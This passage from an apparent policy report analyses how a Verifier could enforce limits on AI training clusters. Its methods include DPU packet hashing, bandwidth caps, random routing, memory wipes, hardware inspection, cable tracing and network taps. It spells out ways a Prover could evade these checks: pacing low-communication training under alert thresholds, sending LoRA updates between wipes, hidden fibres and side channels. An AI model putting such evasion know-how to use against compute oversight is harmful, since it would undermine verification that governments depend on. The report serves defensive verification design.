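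The hashes themselves also add up. A full 400 Gbit/s link carries about 12 million packets of 4,096 bytes per second. At 16 bytes per hash, the record grows by about 17 terabytes a day for each link in one direction, or 34 petabytes for all 2,048 adapters. Shorter hashes would save space but make accidental matches common. With N possible hashes, the expected number of packets before two different ones produce the same hash is about

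√(πN/2).

For 64-bit hashes, this is 5.4 billion packets, which the link would carry in about seven and a half minutes. With 128-bit hashes, it would take tens of thousands of years. Ordinary network checksums are unsuitable because, as Amodo showed, someone can change a message and then adjust a few spare characters to keep the checksum the same.

Sampling would make the DPU more useful. At 162 Gbit/s, it could hash about 40% of the packets on a full link. If the Prover could not predict which packets the DPU would choose, an undeclared transfer of 10 packets would have a 0.6% chance of escaping the sample entirely. The Verifier would still have to recognise that a sampled packet did not belong to the declared work. A sample also cannot serve as a complete record for repeating a job.

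BlueField-4 has 64 cores, within the range that Amodo thought might be enough for 400 Gbit/s. ServeTheHome gives its memory bandwidth as 275 gigabytes per second. If hashing took two memory transfers per packet, as before, 800 Gbit/s of traffic would need about 200 gigabytes per second, leaving little for the DPU's other work. The tray's back-end traffic would need about 1,600 gigabytes per second, almost six times the DPU's total memory bandwidth. The SuperNICs would also have to copy all of that traffic to the DPU, which ASTRA is not designed to do. ASTRA may therefore be good for enforcing limits on the back-end network, but it cannot hash all of the network's traffic.

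### Cisco's move from switches to servers

Cisco has chosen DPUs partly for their performance, although Amodo's results might suggest that they are too slow for modern networks. In a presentation summarised by Tech Field Day, Cisco's Javed Asghar explained that the company's "smart switches", which have built-in firewalls, suit front-end networks for lower-capacity systems. The switches cannot inspect traffic fast enough for newer servers with 400 or 800 Gbit/s connections, so Cisco is moving the firewall to BlueField DPUs in the servers.

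A leaf switch with 32 adapters at 400 Gbit/s receives up to 12.8 Tbit/s from its servers, while a DPU on one of those links handles only 400 Gbit/s in each direction. Cisco's firewall is stateful, meaning it tracks every connection, and dividing that work among many DPUs avoids a bottleneck at the switch.

This argument applies to detailed inspection. Ordinary switches can check partition keys or addresses at full speed, so Cisco's experience does not show that a simple size limit has to run in the servers. The presentation was also about protecting systems that answer users, and Tech Field Day's summary includes no performance measurements.

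Cisco also plans to have the DPU send a record of every packet to a central collector. Each record contains information such as the packet's source and destination, but not its contents. If each record took 50 bytes, an 800 Gbit/s link carrying 4,096-byte packets would produce about 1.2 gigabytes of records per second. Recording each connection instead of each packet would produce far less data and would usually be enough to show how much data each pair of servers exchanged.

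| Task | Data the DPU has to process | Evidence for BlueField |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Headers, with a software decision for each new connection | Standard function in NVIDIA's hardware |
| Count | Packet sizes and matching rules | Standard function in NVIDIA's hardware |
| Record every packet | Headers, plus a new record for each packet | Cisco describes this for 800 Gbit/s links |
| Hash every packet | Every byte | Amodo reached about 162 Gbit/s on BlueField-3 |

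Rules can also take longer to reach one kind of device than another. Cisco's switches use AMD chips for this work, and Asghar estimated that adapting a feature to different hardware takes 20 to 40% more development effort. As a result, new features reach NVIDIA's DPUs and Cisco's switches one to three months apart. A regulator who required the same rule on several manufacturers' devices should expect similar delays.

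### What a DPU can observe of a job

*A Study of Skews, Imbalances, and Pathological Conditions in LLM Inference Deployment* (2025) examines how operators could use BlueField-3 to find performance problems. Khan and Moye argue in it that a DPU can record the exact time of each packet and detect bursts, queues and retransmissions. A Verifier could use the same information to look for training. In the 30-billion-parameter example, a DPU on each back-end link would record about 15 gigabytes leaving every two seconds or so, usually to the same few destinations. Encryption by the server would hide the gradients but not this pattern.

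Khan and Moye assume that traffic between servers passes through the DPU. A DPU on the front-end network would carry only the data that the job loads and saves, not the gradients. That data could still indicate training. Each server needs about 125 kilobytes of training text per step if a token takes four bytes, but a saved copy of the model's parameters takes at least 60 gigabytes. A server that only answers users doesn't need to save new parameters, so repeated transfers of that size would be a sign of training. A Prover could hide them by saving the copies on drives inside the servers.

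Some of a job's activity never reaches a DPU. Khan and Moye list calculations inside an accelerator, work that stays on the main processor, and the NVLink exchanges described earlier, which let a single rack train on its own.

They also suggest that a DPU could watch data move between the main processor and the accelerators over the server's internal bus, PCI Express. They did not test this, and it is doubtful because PCI Express normally delivers data only to the device it is addressed to. A DPU attached to the same server would not automatically receive a copy.

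NVIDIA is developing another way to get information from inside the server. It says the latest version of Argus, its security monitoring software for DPUs, provides "key GPU metrics" without running a program on the server. If these include how busy each accelerator is, a Verifier could notice an isolated rack working at full capacity for weeks while sending almost nothing to users. That would be a reason to inspect the rack, though it would not show what the accelerators were calculating.

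## Setting a bandwidth cap at the switch or at the server

A bandwidth cap is easier to enforce than a hashing rule, because the device only has to count bytes and hold back the excess. Choosing how high to set the cap is harder. The evidence so far consists of one small experiment, a brief report of a prototype and several sets of calculations.

### The gap between training and inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each node sends and receives a full set of gradients at every step. (A node here means a group of accelerators that holds one copy of the model.) At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.34 terabytes in each direction. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average traffic is

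2 × 1.34 TB / 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second,

which they round to 10^11. For inference, they assume a node of 72 accelerators that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second.

Training needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication as answering users. Unlike copies of a model in training, copies that answer users do not need to exchange any data with each other.

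To turn this gap into a cap, a Verifier has to decide how much slower training should become. Let D be the data each node must send per step, T the time a step takes on a fast network and β the cap in each direction. If the accelerators can compute while they send, the cap multiplies the training time by

D / (β × T)

whenever this is more than 1. Scher and Thiergart suggest a slowdown of about 100 times. For DeepSeek-R1, a cap of 1.3 gigabytes per second would achieve that, and it is over 900 times what inference needs. The Verifier would have a wide range to choose from if the Prover trained in the ordinary way.

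The useful slowdown also depends on how many accelerators the Prover could be hiding. If it secretly has 1% as many as it has declared, it can train on those without a cap at a hundredth of the speed. Slowing the declared accelerators by much more than 100 times would then gain the Verifier little.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend separate caps for input and output, based on what the Prover says a pod is doing. A pod that generates long answers produces text slowly, so it can work with a very low output cap. During training, a pod has to send its own updates and receive those of other pods, so a tight cap on output alone can slow training.

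### A test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 accelerators, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert if traffic exceeded a threshold. The system measured traffic but did not slow the link.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
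|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models, one of them a mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Answering text prompts | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating an image every two seconds | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 MB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Videos caused less traffic than images because the accelerators took much longer to produce each one. Based on these results, the pair suggest alerts at 1 megabyte per second and at 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for steady traffic because it averages about 0.56 megabytes per second. It also catches a Prover who sends data between the 15-second samples. Neither threshold would suit a busy 72-accelerator rack, which they estimate needs 1.4 megabytes per second for text, so a cap has to grow with the size of the pod.

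The last row of the table shows an attempt to evade the alerts with DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works like this:

1. Several groups of accelerators start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each group trains alone for many steps, 500 in this test.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference to the others.
4. The groups average the differences, update the shared model and start again.

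Each exchange is about as large as an ordinary gradient, but exchanges are rare, so total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alert still detected the training easily because the groups sent their updates in bursts far above 1 megabyte per second.

A more careful Prover could send the same data slowly. At 1 megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours. The ordinary run probably took about 1.4 hours, judging by its total traffic and speed, so the Prover could stay within the 1 MB/s threshold and train about 20 times slower, or about 36 times slower if it also respected the hourly limit. Both slowdowns are well short of 100 times. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this paced version, and they describe their own attempt as naive.

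The biggest limitation is that the monitoring software ran on the Prover's own servers, under the Prover's control. The pair call it "trivially spoofable". It also covered only the main Ethernet adapter and the internal bus, so it would have missed traffic on a management network.

The test hardware was also far from a production cluster, with four accelerators, no NVLink and no RDMA between the servers. Production systems often spread one copy of a model over dozens of accelerators in several servers, which exchange a lot of data while answering a single user. A cap on each server would block that traffic, so the capped boundary has to enclose at least one complete copy of the model.

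### How low-communication training narrows the gap

For larger models, the outcome depends on how often the groups exchange updates and how small those updates can be. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, used SparseLoCo, which compresses DiLoCo's updates by sending only the largest changes at low precision. Their groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each update was 146 times smaller than it would have been in 32-bit numbers.

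The next table applies these methods to a trillion-parameter model. It assumes that each rack trains its own copy, that a step takes 10 seconds and that every method needs the same number of steps. Updates take two bytes per parameter unless compressed.

| Method | Data sent per exchange | Steps between exchanges | Slowdown at 125 MB/s | Slowdown at 10 MB/s | Slowdown at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
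| Ordinary training | 2 TB | 1 | 1,600× | 20,000× | 200,000× |
| DiLoCo | 2 TB | 500 | 3× | 40× | 400× |
| SparseLoCo | 27 GB | 30 | None | 9× | 91× |

With SparseLoCo at 10 megabytes per second, a rack would compute for five minutes and then need about 46 minutes to send its update. Training would take about 10 times as long if the rack could not compute while sending.

These figures could be too favourable to the Prover. Covenant-72B is small by frontier standards, and its training used only about 20 groups. A frontier cluster would have hundreds or thousands of racks, and training might need more steps with that many groups. The table also counts only the data each rack sends. As with the sparse gradients described earlier, the combined update that a rack receives could be much larger than 27 gigabytes.

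But the methods are still improving, and the Verifier can lower the cap in response only as far as inference allows.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines a cap with two further restrictions. The company has not yet built the design or tested it against attacks. It has four main parts:

- Each pod is just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. The example is a GB200 NVL72 rack for a model of 6 trillion parameters.
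- A device at the pod's connection to the outside limits traffic to 1 Gbit/s, or 125 megabytes per second, in each direction. It averages the traffic over 60 seconds.
- A router sends every incoming request to a pod chosen at random, and pods cannot contact each other directly.
- Inspectors and cameras check that nobody adds hidden connections.

Lucid based the cap on the most a rack could plausibly need. Text input would take 5 to 6 megabytes per second including overhead, but a workload with many images could reach 60. Output would be 1 to 2 megabytes per second for text and up to about 10 for embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts. The cap is at least twice the highest of these figures, so a Prover who follows the rule should not notice it.

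The random router and the closed pods would be more noticeable. A model could no longer search the web or run code from inside its pod. It would have to send a request to software outside, which would do the work and return the result as a new prompt. A follow-up question would usually reach a different pod, so the user's software would have to send the whole conversation again.

Lucid estimates that these restrictions would slow the training of a 60-trillion-parameter model by a factor of at least 350. It produced the estimate with Anthropic's Claude, and readers can check the main steps by hand.

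Training needs more memory than inference because the accelerators must hold gradients and other working data as well as the parameters. At eight bytes per parameter, a 60-trillion-parameter model needs 480 terabytes. A rack has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, so one copy takes up 16 racks. The Prover would have to divide the model's layers into 16 stages and pass each token's intermediate values from rack to rack. Each token crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back. If the values take up 32 kilobytes at each crossing and the Prover compresses them fourfold, each token adds about 246 kilobytes of traffic between racks.

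Without restrictions, each rack's share of the training would be 12,000 tokens per second. This would require

12,000 × 246 kB ≈ 2.9 GB per second,

about 24 times the cap. The random router multiplies the cost again. Only one rack in 16 holds the next stage, so the Prover must send the data 16 times on average before it reaches a useful rack. The two factors together give a slowdown of about 380 times, which Lucid rounds down to 350.

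The slowdown depends heavily on the assumptions. It is about 1,500 times without compression, but falls to about 140 times if the Prover can compress the values eightfold and use an unusually narrow model. Nobody has demonstrated either at this scale. The worst case for the Verifier is a slowdown of only about 25 times, which occurs if the Prover can choose which racks sit behind each router. The Prover can then put all the racks for one stage behind the same router, so that every random choice reaches a useful rack.

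Lucid Computing therefore recommends that an auditor decide which racks are assigned to which routers and reshuffle the assignments regularly. After each reshuffle, the Prover would need 30 to 70 hours to move a rack's training data with the cap in place.

### Why the estimates range from 10 to 350 times

Lucid's slowdown is far higher than the tenfold slowdown for SparseLoCo, even though Lucid's cap is 12.5 times looser. Most of the difference comes from the size of the model relative to the pod.

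| Assumption | SparseLoCo calculation | Lucid's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Cap per rack | 10 MB/s | 125 MB/s |
| Racks needed for one copy | 1 | 16 |
| Data that crosses the cap | One update every 30 steps | Intermediate values for every token |
| Compression | 146 times, compared with 32-bit values | 4 times, compared with 16-bit values |
| Effect of random routing | None | Multiplies the slowdown by 16 |
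| Slowdown | About 10 times | At least 350 times |

At eight bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 8 terabytes and fits in one rack. The intermediate values then stay on the rack's NVLink network, where the cap has no effect. Random routing doesn't help either, because every rack holds the same model and can use any update it receives. Under Lucid's cap, a rack could send a 27-gigabyte SparseLoCo update in under four minutes. Each rack computes for five minutes between exchanges, so the cap might not slow this training at all.

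Lucid acknowledges that its design targets only models larger than those the pods can run. However, its memory figures imply that one rack could hold the training data for a model of about 3.8 trillion parameters, more than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A Verifier could not use the 350 figure to support a rule against training new models of that size.

Low-communication training has also been used for larger models since Lucid's analysis, which puts the largest public DiLoCo-type runs at about 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is about seven times that size.

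One way a Verifier could tighten the design is to allow less memory in each pod. Inference needs about one byte per parameter, plus working space, while training needs at least eight. A pod with two bytes of memory per parameter could therefore run a model, but the Prover would need at least four such pods to train it, and the intermediate values would have to travel between pods over the capped connections.

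The other option is to set lower caps for pods that handle only text. With the same twofold margin, an output cap of 4 megabytes per second would be enough. At that cap, the calculation for SparseLoCo gives a slowdown of about 23 times, and the one for uncompressed DiLoCo gives 100 times.

### Removing the back-end network

A Prover could also remove the fast network entirely. Plan A, the central proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would physically remove it from clusters that are supposed to run only inference. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

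An inspector can check for missing cables more easily than check a switch's settings, and the Verifier doesn't have to trust any software. But removing the cables would do little by itself, because the front-end network is also fast. In a server design from Cisco, eight back-end SuperNICs and two front-end DPUs each run at 400 Gbit/s, so without the SuperNICs the server keeps a fifth of its bandwidth, or 100 gigabytes per second. In the earlier example with a 30-billion-parameter model, the all-reduce would take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.3. The accelerators compute for 1.8 seconds per step, so good software could hide the entire delay.

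Removing the back-end network therefore works only if the front-end network is capped. Removal helps mainly by leaving fewer paths to cap.

Some inference also uses the back-end network. Many operators process a user's prompt on one set of accelerators and generate the answer on another, which requires moving a large block of stored intermediate values, the "KV cache", between them. Under the cap, operators would have to keep both jobs within one rack, unless the rule allowed small groups of racks to share their own back-end network. Each group could then train a larger model internally.

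### Where to apply the cap

A rate limiter usually keeps a running allowance in bytes. The allowance grows at the permitted rate up to a fixed maximum, and each packet uses some of it. When the allowance runs out, the device delays or drops packets. The maximum determines how large a burst can be. A one-minute average under Lucid's cap would allow a burst of up to 7.5 gigabytes, which helps with irregular user traffic but does not raise the long-term rate.

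A Verifier could put this limiter in a DPU, at a leaf switch port, or at the uplink that connects a whole pod to the outside. The table compares these options for the 128-rack GB200 cluster described earlier, assuming one DPU per tray and one uplink per rack.

| | DPU | Leaf switch port | Pod uplink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to configure | 2,304 DPUs | 9,216 ports on 512 switches | 128 uplinks |
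| Smallest unit it can limit | One tray | One adapter | One rack |
| Loading a model | Exception for an approved server's address | Front-end route, or an exception for an approved address | One controlled entrance for each rack |
| Paths outside the cap | Back-end adapters in most designs, and NVLink | Front-end network and NVLink | NVLink inside the rack, and any second link out of it |
| Effect if the limiter stops working | One tray loses its connection or its cap | Up to 18 adapters lose theirs | The whole rack loses its connection or its cap |

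A single cap at the rack's uplink can work better than a separate cap on each tray, because the trays share one allowance. Suppose the Verifier wants a rack of 18 trays to send no more than 18 megabytes per second. Capping each tray at 1 megabyte per second produces the right total, but legitimate traffic is uneven. If one tray handles most of the requests, it will hit its limit while the others are idle. Raising every tray's cap to 5 megabytes per second would solve that problem, but it would also allow the rack to send 90 megabytes per second.

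Leaf ports have an additional problem if a pod contains several racks. Each port carries traffic between racks in the pod as well as traffic leaving it, so the switch must check each packet's destination and limit only the traffic leaving the pod. Uplinks don't need this check because they carry only traffic entering or leaving the pod.

Of the three locations, only the DPU has a reported working prototype. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design used DPUs to build a bandwidth limiter for individual trays in 2026. They regard its success as support for this kind of rule, but give no figures for its accuracy or for how it performed against attacks. The prototype is evidence that a DPU can cap the traffic that passes through it, which in the Cisco server means only traffic on the two front-end connections.

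A bandwidth cap at any of the three locations has to allow for operators loading models. A 6-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes about 13 hours to load at 125 MB/s and about a week at 10 MB/s. In the two-server test, loading a model exceeded the 1 MB/s threshold even though the workload followed the rule.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or loading models through a server that the Verifier trusts. That server would check that the model is on an approved list, then send it into the pod at full speed. The exception needs to apply only to incoming data, so the output cap can stay. A pod uplink suits this best because the trusted server can have its own connection there. A DPU or switch would have to recognise the server by its address, which another device might copy.

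The Verifier also has to know what happens when a limiter restarts or loses power. On a BlueField DPU, the startup rules have to include the cap, because the default rules open the connection without one. A switch that restarts from an old configuration could remove the cap from all its ports at once. Some inline devices have a bypass that keeps traffic flowing during a power failure, which is sensible in an ordinary data centre but here would remove the cap for a whole rack.

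Lucid suggests placing two limiters in a row, one made by each side. If one fails open, the other still enforces the cap. But a fault in either limiter can cut off the rack.

### Reinforcement learning and small updates

These calculations concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text and every parameter changes. The case for a cap is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so a cap that lets a rack answer users at full speed doesn't slow this step either.

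A Prover could use its declared racks for this and calculate the updates on a much smaller hidden cluster. By Lucid's estimate, a rack running a very large model produces about 100,000 tokens per second, which is only 400 kilobytes per second of text. The cap would mainly slow the return path, since the racks need the updated model from time to time. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes 28 hours to arrive at 10 megabytes per second, or a little over two hours at 125.

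The Prover can shorten the transfer by training only a small part of the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. If these amount to 0.1% of a trillion parameters, an update is 2 gigabytes and takes 200 seconds to send at 10 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a cap may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, and leave a full analysis to later research.

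Erasing each rack's memory at regular intervals could help against large updates. In tests for Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the Prover fills a device's memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the Verifier supplies. The Verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A Prover can answer reliably only if it has overwritten the memory's previous contents.

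Scaling up from measurements on smaller hardware, Amodo Design estimates that wiping a GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes without its drives and about 24 hours with them. Daily wipes would therefore be practical only if the operator kept the drives outside the rack, and the racks would still lose about 3% of their time, plus the time to reload the approved model. At 10 megabytes per second, no more than 864 gigabytes could enter a rack between wipes, which is too little for a complete trillion-parameter model. A 2-gigabyte LoRA update would still get through, and the Prover could send it again after every wipe.

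## Checking for substituted hardware and unrecorded links

A bandwidth cap, a list of approved ports or a packet filter works only if the cluster contains the devices the Verifier approved and no other path connects the servers. A Prover could weaken any of these rules by replacing a device, changing its firmware or adding a cable. Inspectors can look for such changes, but nobody appears to have published a trial measuring how often they would find them in an AI cluster. The evidence comes from design studies, cost estimates and calculations.

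### Replacing a switch or an adapter

Switches seem easier to substitute than adapters. A switch is a separate box with standard sockets, so a technician can disconnect it and install another, while an adapter sits inside a server. An Ethernet operator can also buy the replacement from a different company, since Nokia, Arista and Cisco all sell data-centre switches that work with other manufacturers' adapters that follow the same standards. An InfiniBand operator has much less choice, because NVIDIA supplies nearly all current InfiniBand switches and adapters.

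However, a pluggable adapter is a card in a standard slot, and technicians routinely swap faulty ones. Baker and colleagues group adapters with InfiniBand links and switches because all of them are more modular than the links between accelerators and have more open specifications, which makes them easier to replace or modify. Baker and colleagues were considering where a Verifier could add monitoring, but the same features would help a Prover remove it.

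A replacement adapter is useful only if the accelerators work with it. In the two-server test described earlier, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained models on A100 accelerators over plain Ethernet, without InfiniBand or the usual direct path between the network and accelerator memory. This shows that the A100 doesn't need a particular kind of adapter for training. But the A100 dates from 2020, and the test doesn't show whether the same is true of newer rack-scale systems. Efficient training on a large cluster would also still need a fast adapter with RDMA.

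Some manufacturers build the adapters into a circuit board that also holds other parts of the server. Substituting an adapter then means replacing the whole board, which costs more and changes a serial number that an inspector can check. But the server may also have free slots or front-end ports, so the inspector has to look for added adapters as well as replaced ones.

The table compares the devices for one unit of the 2,048-accelerator network, which has 256 accelerators in 32 servers and eight leaf switches.

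| Device | Work needed to substitute one | Alternative suppliers | Number in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet leaf switch | Swap a box and reconnect 64 cables | Several | 8 |
| InfiniBand leaf switch | Swap a box and reconnect 64 cables | Very few | 8 |
| Pluggable adapter | Open a server and swap a card | Several for Ethernet, very few for InfiniBand | 256, in 32 servers |
| Board-integrated adapter | Replace a circuit board | Usually only the server's manufacturer | 256, in 32 servers |

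Switches are therefore easier to substitute mainly because there are fewer of them. To alter a whole unit, a Prover would have to change eight switches or open 32 servers to change their adapters. The public evidence doesn't show that a single switch is easier to replace than a single pluggable adapter. There is stronger evidence that a switch is easier to replace than a built-in adapter, which is also harder to replace than a pluggable one.

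### Sixteen inspections in the 2,048-accelerator network

The network has 64 leaf switches and 256 servers. Suppose the Prover alters either all eight leaf switches in one unit or all 32 of its servers, and an inspector has time to examine 16 devices. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a formula for the chance of finding at least one altered device. If the Prover has altered a share p of the devices and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance is

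1 − (1 − p)^n.

One unit contains an eighth of the leaf switches and an eighth of the servers, so the formula gives the same answer for both, about 88%. The true figures are slightly higher because the inspector would not check the same device twice. For leaf switches, the chance is

1 − (56/64 × 55/63 × … × 41/49) ≈ 91%,

and for servers it is

1 − (224/256 × 223/255 × … × 209/241) ≈ 89%.

Inspecting all 64 switches would take much less work than inspecting all 256 servers. But for a random sample of the same size, having fewer devices barely improves the chance of finding an altered one, because that chance depends mostly on the share of devices the Prover has altered.

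Switches have a larger advantage if the Prover alters only one or two devices. This could happen if two servers act as a bridge between groups that are supposed to be separate.

| Altered devices | Chance of finding one, 16 of 64 leaf switches | Chance of finding one, 16 of 256 servers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 6% |
| Two | 44% | 12% |
| A whole unit | 91% | 89% |
| A whole unit, if inspectors recognise only half of the altered devices they examine | 67% | 65% |

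To have a 90% chance of finding one of two altered devices, the inspector would need to check 44 of the leaf switches or 175 of the servers. A small random sample is therefore a weak defence against a bridge, whichever device the Verifier relies on.

Repeated visits help if the alteration stays in place. With a new random sample each time, an inspector would find an altered unit within two visits about 99% of the time in either case. The inspector should choose the devices on arrival and make sure nobody moves or replaces them before the check.

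Inspecting switches can also cause more disruption than inspecting servers. Taking a server out of service stops eight accelerators, so 16 server inspections affect 128. In a rail network, taking out one leaf switch disconnects one adapter in each of 32 servers and may interrupt a job on all 256 accelerators. An operator could avoid much of this disruption by keeping inspected spare switches ready.

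The last row of the table shows that the quality of an inspection matters more than the choice between switches and servers. MIRI describes several levels:

- A visual check is quick enough to cover most of a data centre's units, but it finds only obvious changes.
- Opening a server takes it out of service and can reveal parts the Prover did not declare, such as an extra drive.
- An X-ray can show differences from a known genuine device. Companies already use this method to find counterfeit electronic parts.
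- A destructive teardown in a laboratory gives the Verifier almost unlimited time to look for a hidden component.

MIRI is unsure whether even a teardown would give the inspector an advantage over a state that had altered its supply chain. It still expects some deterrence, because the Prover cannot know what the laboratory would miss. MIRI bases its conclusions on a three-week research project.

### From the inventory to the byte counters

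Inspectors could carry out five checks in the order below. Each finds some faults that the checks before it can miss.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Missing, additional or replaced devices | Changed firmware, or a copied label on a different device |
| Attestation | Unapproved or outdated firmware | Devices that cannot attest, altered chips and incorrect traffic rules |
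| Cable tracing | Undeclared links, wrong connections and devices placed between two ends | Hidden fibres, and cables that somebody adds later |
| Seals and cameras | Opened equipment and changes between visits | Changes made before installation, or through software |
| Byte counts at both ends | Traffic lost or added on a declared link, or one false counter | Links missing from the list, or false counters that agree |

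The inventory should record the serial number and position of every switch, adapter, cable and optical transceiver (the module that turns electrical signals into light). On InfiniBand, the static topology file provides a list to compare with the equipment. A serial number is more useful if the Verifier also knows where the device came from. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and ownership of random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed. A Verifier could do the same for switches and adapters.

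**Attestation** comes next because an inventory can't show whether a device's firmware has been altered. It works for switches much as it does for DPUs, if the switch has the necessary hardware. The Verifier also needs trustworthy reference values to compare with the device's measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the Verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer's values, it and the Prover could create their own by simulating an approved startup together.

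A device that passes a check once could run different firmware the next day. To detect this, Baker and colleagues propose either sending the device requests at random times that it must answer quickly, or using a hardware counter that records any period when it runs without approved firmware. They propose these methods for AI chips, and existing switches might not support them.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya is more sceptical of attestation between rival states. His design treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made the chip domestically. He cites research in which engineers altered a chip's electrical properties without adding circuits, which made the change nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope, so a correct attestation from such a chip would prove very little.

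**Cable tracing** covers 4,096 cables in the example network, 2,048 between adapters and leaf switches and 2,048 between leaf and spine switches. The inspector follows each cable to both ends, compares them with the wiring plan, and briefly disconnects the cable to check that the expected ports lose their signal. At full size, the network uses every switch port, so anyone who connects an undeclared cable to a switch must remove a declared one. The subnet manager or a physical check can reveal the missing link. This does not help detect a direct cable between two servers, which uses no switch port.

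Optical fibre is hard to find by eye because it is less than a millimetre thick and can run inside almost any solid object. MIRI's example defence puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks and brings the cables, air and cooling water through known openings, so the inspector can concentrate on those openings. But eight NVL72 racks contain 576 accelerators, and the enclosure would not stop undeclared cables inside it.

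MIRI also considers channels that need no network cable, including sound, radio signals and power lines. In one of the fastest laboratory demonstrations it cites, researchers sent about 17 megabits per second (Mbit/s) through six centimetres of steel. A 400 Gbit/s adapter is more than 20,000 times faster, so a hidden fibre is a much bigger threat to a rule on cluster size. The slower channels still matter for a tight bandwidth cap, because 17 Mbit/s is about 2 megabytes per second (MB/s), twice the 1 MB/s cap discussed earlier. MIRI estimates that filters, jamming, sensors and enclosures could reduce all such channels to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cluster's cost.

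**Seals and cameras** cover the time between visits. For the Verifier's own equipment, MIRI suggests transparent resin containing reflective particles. The particles form a random pattern that is hard to copy, and the inspector can compare it with an earlier record. A similar seal could protect the cover of a switch or an unused port. But operators often replace faulty parts, so a broken seal may result from an ordinary repair. The Verifier would need a record of each repair and would have to inspect the equipment again before resealing it.

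Cankaya expects cameras and seals to help but doubts that they can fully protect against a highly capable state in the near future. His design also relies on continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they handle, possibly by guards from several countries. Inspectors check a random sample of the seals and other critical parts. A camera would not show a change made through the switch's management software.

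**Comparing byte counts** is the only one of the five checks that uses the traffic on the link. Every link has a counter at each end, so the number of bytes an adapter sends should match the number the leaf switch receives. If the adapter's counter shows 1,000 terabytes sent in a day but the switch's counter shows only 900 received, either one counter is wrong or the missing 100 terabytes left the link before reaching the switch. The idea comes from ordinary network accounting, and nobody appears to have tested it as a way to enforce computing rules.

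Small differences between the two counters are normal. The two devices may count packet headers differently, and link errors can cause packets to be lost. If the Verifier reads one counter a second later than the other, the totals on a full 400 Gbit/s link can differ by 50 gigabytes. The link can carry 4,320 terabytes in a day, so when daily totals are compared, a one-second difference is only about 0.001%.

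Even a small tolerance can hide a lot of data on a fast link. If the Verifier ignores differences below 0.1%, about 4.3 terabytes a day could disappear from a full link without causing an alarm. That equals 72 complete gradients for the 30-billion-parameter model used earlier. On a link capped at 125 megabytes per second, the same tolerance allows only 11 gigabytes a day.

The comparison has to use the two ends of each link. Comparing everything that enters a switch with everything that leaves it would not work on clusters with SHARP, because the switches combine gradients.

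Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that any report of network traffic must include every link between servers, and its figures must be unaltered. Comparing the totals from both ends of a link helps detect altered figures if different parties control the two counters, but if the Prover controls both, it can make them agree. The comparison doesn't help detect links missing from the report, because they have no totals to compare.

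A mismatch also doesn't prove a violation. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the Verifier treats every technical fault as cheating, while a Prover could exploit a Verifier who dismisses every mismatch as a fault. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

### Independent network taps

A network tap can count or record traffic without relying on the device at either end of the link. The simplest kind is a passive optical splitter, which joins the glass cores of two fibres so that a fixed share of the light goes to the Verifier's equipment. It has no software, so the Prover cannot switch it off through a management system. Cankaya points out that an inspector can examine the glass with a microscope, which is far easier than checking a chip.

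In the tap study mentioned earlier, published under the name nacicankaya, Cankaya estimates the cost of taps in different places. The table also applies his figures to the 2,048-accelerator cluster. At his price of about $12 million per 256-accelerator unit, including buildings and power, the cluster would cost $96 million.

| Location of the taps | Share of data centre cost | Cost for the example cluster | Traffic they can capture |
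|---|---|---|---|
| External boundary | Under 0.01% | Under $10,000 | Prompts, answers, files and commands that enter or leave |
| Storage network | About 0.3 to 0.5% | $290,000 to $480,000 | Models and data that servers load or save |
| Optical back-end links | About 0.2 to 1.5% | $190,000 to $1.4 million | A random sample of gradients and other intermediate values |

These figures cover only the equipment and exclude the physical security that would prevent a Prover from bypassing the taps. Guards and enclosures at the external boundary would probably cost far more than the taps.

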